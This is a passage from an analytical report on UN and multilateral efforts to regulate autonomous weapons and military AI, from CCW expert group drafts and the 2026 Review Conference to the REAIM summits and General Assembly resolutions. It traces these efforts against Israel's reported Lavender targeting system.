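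The definition also gives armies an incentive to add superficial human approval. The draft asked states to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over autonomous weapons and to counter automation bias, but these provisions cover a system only if no operator intervenes in its tasks. An army could add to such a weapon a person who approves every target within seconds, then argue that this person intervenes, so the system is no longer an autonomous weapon and the provisions no longer apply. The July 2024 sentence would have blocked that argument.

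The December draft advised states to limit how many attacks an autonomous weapon can make and to restrict its use to "military objects". Taken literally, the second limit rules out targeting individual people, which is what Abraham's sources said Lavender was for. The draft contains nothing on decision-support systems, so its limits apply to a system only if it counts as an autonomous weapon.

### Iran and the March 2026 session

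By the time the GGE met on 2 March 2026, campaigners could point to the war on Iran as well as the war in Gaza. Varella (2026) wrote in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* that innocent people in both places were "already paying the price" of AI-enabled digital dehumanisation. Varella also reported that the American military was using Claude, a model made by Anthropic, in its war on Iran. Anthropic prohibited the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons, but this did not prevent its use in the war. Like the GGE's characterisation, a ban worded this way does not cover decision support.

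At the session, the United States refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations rejected this as too weak to protect civilians. Varella treats the American use of AI for targeting as part of the context for the refusal. This connection is plausible but inferred, and delegations that oppose such terms also make the legal argument that the terms do not appear in existing IHL.

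Stop Killer Robots drew the comparison more carefully in a briefing for CCW members that August, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). It gave Ukraine as its example of autonomous weapons on the battlefield. Separately, it listed American operations in Iran and Israeli operations in Gaza as cases where reports had linked "military AI more broadly" to serious harm to civilians. The briefing does not name Lavender, but it links to Abraham's investigation for Gaza and, for Iran, to a Bloomberg story about the American military using AI to speed up its operations. Neither Varella nor the campaign presents evidence that the American software rated individuals as Lavender allegedly did. On this evidence, both cases involve AI that helps an army choose targets faster.

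Meanwhile, support for the draft was growing. The *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) had already called it a sufficient basis for fulfilling the group's mandate. When the March session opened, over 40 states wanted to start negotiations based on the rolling text, and by the end of the week over 70 did. Campaigners welcomed this and cited software used in Gaza as a reason to hurry, although the text would not have covered that software.

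### The GGE's final report

The Chair revised the text again in June 2026, turned it into a draft final report in July, and circulated a new version on 3 September, the day before the group's mandate ran out. He asked delegations to leave paragraph 25 alone that day because he was "still doing some thinking" about it, according to the United Nations transcript. Judging by the order of the paragraphs, paragraph 25 was probably the characterisation. He moved discussion of the paragraphs on human judgement and control to an informal meeting that evening. Outsiders are therefore unlikely to find out who shaped the wording that matters most for a system like Lavender.

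The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as defining these weapons and as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The following week the Chair presented it to the committee preparing the Review Conference, where CCW members decide on future work. United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of the committee's meeting, records his list of what the group had agreed: a characterisation, the application of IHL with related prohibitions and regulations, a requirement of control and human judgement, and measures on risk reduction and responsibility. He did not mention decision support, and nothing in his account suggests that the group had widened its subject.

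Austria told the same committee that the outcome was "quite below our expectations". It said that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Austria and Brazil also regretted that the Chair had earlier removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring unlawful autonomous weapons. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations.

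The wider subject of military AI came up marginally during the final session. UNODA (2026) lists a lunchtime side event on 1 September with "Military AI Beyond Weapons" in its title. Two days later, Portugal said in the plenary that the ethical and legal framework for military AI was lacking or unclear. It used this point to urge flexibility on the draft, but did not propose extending the draft.

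### The November 2026 Review Conference

The GGE had recommended that the Review Conference endorse its elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol, arguing that more deliberation would settle nothing. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

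Delegates reached a compromise in the early hours of 21 November, agreeing to launch "the elaboration of an international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years, the conference's president, Julien Thoni, told reporters. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The resulting rules could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia, while Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) blamed Russia for blocking formal negotiations.

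States that want binding rules sooner may have another route in Article 8 of the Convention, which Stop Killer Robots pointed to in its August briefing. Under Article 8, a state can propose a protocol in writing, and a majority of members, 65 or more, can then bring about a negotiating conference.

Thoni told AFP that the coming work should establish which weapons IHL forbids and which ones states can regulate. Software that only nominates targets has no obvious place in that description. The campaign's director, Nicole van Rooijen, warned in response that armies were already deploying "autonomous weapons technology, including AI in the targeting cycle". Her wording counts systems like Lavender as autonomous weapons technology, but the campaign's briefing three months earlier had treated the two separately, and in 2024 the campaign had said outright that Lavender is not an autonomous weapon.

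A state could still try to bring decision support into the next two years of talks. The December 2025 draft expressly allowed later changes to the characterisation, but the only kind it specified was excluding certain types of systems.

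## Lavender at the UN General Assembly and the Seoul summit on military AI

Governments met in Seoul for the second REAIM summit on military AI ten days after the GGE's August 2024 session ended. That December, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the same subject.

### Seoul, September 2024

The summit took place on 9 and 10 September, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. Government representatives from 96 countries attended, including the United States and China, according to a Reuters story in Dawn, *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military* (2024). At the end, 61 states supported a "Blueprint for Action", according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024).

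Israel did not endorse the Blueprint. Brianna Rosen, who moderated a panel in Seoul, noted in Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024) that Israel had not endorsed the "Call to Action" from the first summit in The Hague or the American-led Political Declaration on military AI either. It is unclear whether Israel sent a delegation, because the South Korean ministry did not name the more than 90 states that it said joined the ministerial roundtable. China attended but did not endorse the Blueprint, although it had endorsed the Call to Action.

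In paragraph 4 of the Blueprint (REAIM, 2024), the endorsing states recognise that the uses of AI deserving "particular policy attention" could include "AI-enabled decision-support systems for combat operations", as well as AI-enabled weapons and AI in cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. Lavender, as the officers described it, easily fits the wording on decision support. But if it is only a database, as the army says, a government could dispute that it is "AI-enabled".

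The Blueprint names no conflict, army or targeting system, and it does not contain the word "target". It mentions the protection of civilians once, in paragraph 2, where the endorsing states say that AI may help armies protect civilians by making them more precise, much as Schmitt argues about Israel's software. The preamble refers to "humanitarian" risks without describing any. Paragraph 3 describes dangers that include biased data, misuse, arms races and escalation.

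Two clauses in paragraph 9 of the Blueprint bear on the 20-second check. One calls for "appropriate human involvement" in the military use of AI, including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. The other says staff should be able to "adequately understand, explain, trace and trust" what the software produces. If B.'s account is right, an officer who had only confirmed that a target was a man could not have traced why Lavender had marked him, so the check would not have met the second clause. But the Blueprint does not define "appropriate" or "adequately". It also encourages officers to trust the output but does not mention automation bias.

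Campaigners had tried to put Gaza on the agenda. Before the summit, Stop Killer Robots wrote in *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024) that Israel had used "a system that suggested human targets to strike". That description fits Lavender better than it fits the Gospel, though the campaign named neither. It asked governments to say whether the reported practice was acceptable and saw little use in the discussions if they could not, but the Blueprint does not answer the question.

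Rosen reports only one reference to Gaza at the summit itself. Chinese representatives privately expressed concern in a breakout session about Israel's use of AI in the territory. China then declined to endorse the Blueprint, while the United States, Israel's main ally, endorsed it. Whether a government endorsed the Blueprint is therefore a poor guide to its view on Gaza. South Korean companies were exhibiting military AI in the hotel lobby, and Alexi Drew, a technology adviser at the ICRC, complained more generally that companies just outside the doors were "actively selling the very systems" that needed regulation.

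Rosen found that participants broadly agreed the debate had focused on autonomous weapons for too long and stayed too abstract. Participants in several sessions called for case studies of how armies actually use AI, for which Lavender would have been an obvious choice.

### Two resolutions with different subjects

The Netherlands and South Korea, which had started the REAIM summits, brought military AI to the General Assembly that autumn. The Assembly was already dealing with autonomous weapons, and Austria had sponsored a resolution on them in 2023. Since December 2024 it has handled the two subjects on parallel tracks, which *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes in SIPRI's yearbook.

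| | Autonomous weapons | Military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Austria | The Netherlands and South Korea |
| 2024 resolution | 79/62, 2 December | 79/239, 24 December |
| What it set in motion | Two days of consultations in New York, May 2025 | A report by the Secretary-General, June 2025 |
| 2025 resolution | 80/57: 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstentions | 80/58: 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstentions |
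| What it set in motion | No specific meeting | Three days of exchanges in Geneva, June 2026 |
| Could the track cover Lavender? | Only if Lavender counts as an autonomous weapon | Yes |

The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, passed Resolution 79/62 on 5 November 2024 by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). The vote in the full Assembly was 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). The United States voted in favour and Israel abstained.

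Resolution 79/239 has the more useful scope for Lavender because it asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI "in areas other than" lethal autonomous weapons. A government that keeps Lavender out of the GGE by arguing that it is not an autonomous weapon in effect places it within the resolution's scope. Palestine called Lavender an autonomous weapon, which awkwardly assigned it to the GGE, whose working definition excludes it.

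According to UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, the second track grew out of the REAIM summits and the American declaration. In its submission to the Secretary-General, UNIDIR wrote that these initiatives had moved the debate beyond autonomous weapons and that resolution 79/239 built on their momentum, which it did not attribute to Lavender.

### The Secretary-General's reports

António Guterres's report *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (United Nations, 2024) is dated 1 July 2024, less than three months after Abraham's investigation. It summarises 91 replies to the Assembly's 2023 request. The Stop Killer Robots campaign's *Overview of submissions to the United Nations Secretary-General pursuant to Resolution 78/241* (2024) shows that 58 replies came from states and intergovernmental bodies, including 49 from individual states. Of those 58, 35 clearly supported negotiating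 a binding instrument.

At least one submission to the UN Secretary-General cited reporting on Gaza. In a footnote, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Submission on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* cited a December 2023 Guardian article on how Israel used the Gospel to select bombing targets. Like Lavender, the Gospel is a decision-support system, so the centre was already using evidence from outside the usual definition of autonomous weapons. Israel wrote in its submission that weapons based on emerging technologies may serve "both military necessity and humanitarian considerations".

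Guterres received 49 submissions for the report on military AI, 31 of them from member states. Bruun and colleagues compare those 31 with the 73 states that contributed views on autonomous weapons a year earlier, and infer that governments have more developed positions on autonomous weapons. They are probably right, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because the 73 include states that took part only through a group such as the European Union. Only 49 states wrote individually about autonomous weapons, compared with 31 about military AI.

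Stop Killer Robots addressed Gaza most directly, saying in its submission that it was "horrified" by reports that Israel used decision-support systems there to suggest human targets. It argued that the Secretary-General should not limit the report to peace and security between states, since AI was already contributing to civilian harm. Other submissions were more general. *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, by the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, listed decision support in the use of force first among three urgent subjects and referred to tests of AI in "contemporary conflict zones". The ICRC also sent its views.

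The resulting United Nations report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, came out on 5 June 2025. Governments told Guterres that AI could make armies faster and more accurate, and that it could make fewer errors than people. They also warned that it leaves less time for targeting decisions. Many contributors thought the risks were greatest where AI supports decisions to use force. The report's 11 priorities for future talks include AI systems that "directly support combat operations" and, separately, the governance of data.

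According to *A debate moves from fiction to reality*, a page from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), the report's examples of how armies already use AI include tools that generate strike recommendations and databases used to identify individuals. These resemble the Israeli army's own descriptions of the Gospel and Lavender, although the description of strike-recommendation tools also fits American software.

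In his conclusions, Guterres expressed concern about AI's role in facilitating hostilities in densely populated areas, which recalls his April 2024 remark about the bombing of Gaza. He recommended that states take steps towards a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. Blanchard and Bruun also asked states to consider this option.

### New York, May 2025

Ninety-six states attended the consultations on autonomous weapons on 12 and 13 May 2025. Guterres and the president of the ICRC both called for a binding treaty. Many delegations welcomed the chance to discuss matters that the GGE rarely covers, such as police use of autonomous weapons and their spread to armed groups. Bruun and colleagues report that most nonetheless preferred to keep the main talks in Geneva for now.

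The GGE's Chair, Robert in den Bosch, told the meeting that his group leaves some topics undiscussed because its mandate is narrow, the matter is urgent and the group meets for only a few days a year (*IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). He welcomed other forums that take up those topics.

He also returned to the question behind "nominal human input", the phrase he had removed from the draft nine months earlier. He asked whether an operator who takes a device out of its box before use has intervened, and answered "Probably not", but he did not know exactly where to draw the line. His example concerned a weapon, but the same difficulty arises with an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds.

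### The votes of December 2025

When the Assembly voted again on 1 December 2025, the United States had joined the opposition. The United States, Israel, Russia, North Korea and Burundi voted against both resolutions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Bruun and colleagues suggest that the change of American administration, rising geopolitical tension and objections to particular wording probably explain the shift on autonomous weapons. China abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution but did not oppose or abstain on the military AI resolution.

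In resolution 80/57, the Assembly called on CCW members to complete their draft "with a view to future negotiations", but only encouraged further exchanges elsewhere. States were evidently waiting for the GGE. The military AI resolution went further in practice, since it created the first UN meeting devoted to the subject. When the Netherlands introduced the text, its delegate said the sponsors did "not presume a fixed endpoint", according to a United Nations transcript.

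### Geneva, June 2026

The exchange took place from 15 to 17 June 2026 and was open to all UN members and to observer states, which include Palestine. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that delegates heard about the Maven Smart System, which American forces had used to help identify targets in Iran between February and April. Many participants warned that such tools leave less time for informed judgement and make unnecessary civilian deaths more likely. The officers' account of Lavender raises the same concern, and at this exchange nobody could exclude it for falling outside a definition of weapons.

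The United States did not attend the talks. Israel did not actively participate, according to *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026). The three, who work for the rights groups ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, named Gaza first among the conflicts that had raised expectations for the talks. Human Rights Watch had discussed Lavender by name in its paper for the talks.

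Participants considered measures including a legally binding ban on AI in targeting, a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, and exchanges of information. The ban would clearly cover Lavender. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure, and participants agreed only on a general wish to keep talking. The meeting held 13 sessions over three days, and the one on existing and proposed rules lasted an hour.

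Joris and colleagues write that delegates largely treated data as a neutral input, although armies may obtain it through mass surveillance. This criticism applies to Lavender more than to most military software. They argue that collecting data needs its own legal basis under human rights law, which includes the right to privacy and continues to apply in war. On this argument, the surveillance of Gaza's residents would need a justification even if Lavender had never produced a wrong name and an officer had spent a day reviewing each one. Neither IHL's rules on attacks nor the GGE's definition, which begins with a weapon, directly addresses that question.

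At the Assembly's 81st session, which runs until September 2027, UNODA was to give the First Committee a factual summary of the exchange. Song Si-Jin, a South Korean ambassador, had asked states to use the months after the meeting to work out what the Assembly might do next. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) described a chance to bring the scattered initiatives together in one permanent forum, but predicted that the great powers' reluctance would make this difficult.

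The First Committee adopted a fourth resolution on autonomous weapons on 29 October 2026, with 163 states in support, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Latest news* (2026). Three weeks later, the CCW's Review Conference extended the Geneva work.

### The summit in Spain

The third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, was delayed from September 2025 to February 2026. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said the organisers wanted to move "from principles to implementation". On its background page, the ministry also credits the Seoul Blueprint with principles to ensure "meaningful human control", the standard that campaigners demand, but the Blueprint doesn't contain that phrase. It uses "meaningful" only about engagement with young people, and it calls for "appropriate" measures on the use of force.

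In the meantime, an independent commission set up by the first REAIM summit published its recommendations. According to HCSS's *Responsible by Design*, they include a red line against AI "autonomously selecting and engaging targets". The commission worked on military AI as a whole, but this red line repeats the standard definition of an autonomous weapon and would not have stopped an army from using Lavender with brief human approval. The commission also proposed a permanent multilateral dialogue, which could at least return to the subject.

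### How much a non-binding text can do

Critics object that none of this obliges an army to change anything. Computer Weekly, reporting on the Assembly's first text on autonomous weapons, wrote that only Security Council resolutions are binding within the UN. South Korea brought AI to the Council in September 2025, but for a debate that was not meant to produce a decision. Before the Seoul summit, Stop Killer Robots urged states not to "get distracted" by such initiatives while there was still no treaty.

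Rosen argues from the experience of drone warfare that policy guidance, rules of engagement and codes of conduct may restrain armies more effectively than law does. This fits the account of the officers, who attributed the short checks to their superiors' permission to adopt Lavender's lists. An army can withdraw such permission without a treaty.

But voluntary texts work only if governments want to follow them, and Israel has endorsed none of the three that Rosen discusses. The United States endorsed the Blueprint in 2024, but voted against the military AI resolution in 2025 and stayed away from the exchange in 2026. The forums with the right subject have therefore had little success with two of the governments whose practice matters most.

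Their texts are also vague, and making them binding would not make them clearer. The Blueprint calls for testing, legal reviews and "appropriate risk reduction measures" but does not describe any risk assessment, although the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters in Seoul that it laid out what kind armies should make. If a treaty required "appropriate human involvement", lawyers would argue about the 20-second check much as they do now.

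So many states may agree partly because the wording is vague. On the day 167 states voted for more talks on military AI, the Assembly also adopted a text demanding that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. France and the United Kingdom voted against it. Nuclear weapons are a special case, so the comparison is only suggestive, but sponsors who propose a specific duty for officers approving targets would probably lose votes too.

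Such a duty could still be useful in a non-binding text. It might require an officer to examine the intelligence behind a name and record the reason for approving it, and give the officer the authority to refuse. Governments that endorsed it could write it into their armies' procedures, and outsiders could use it as a standard for judging an account like B.'s.
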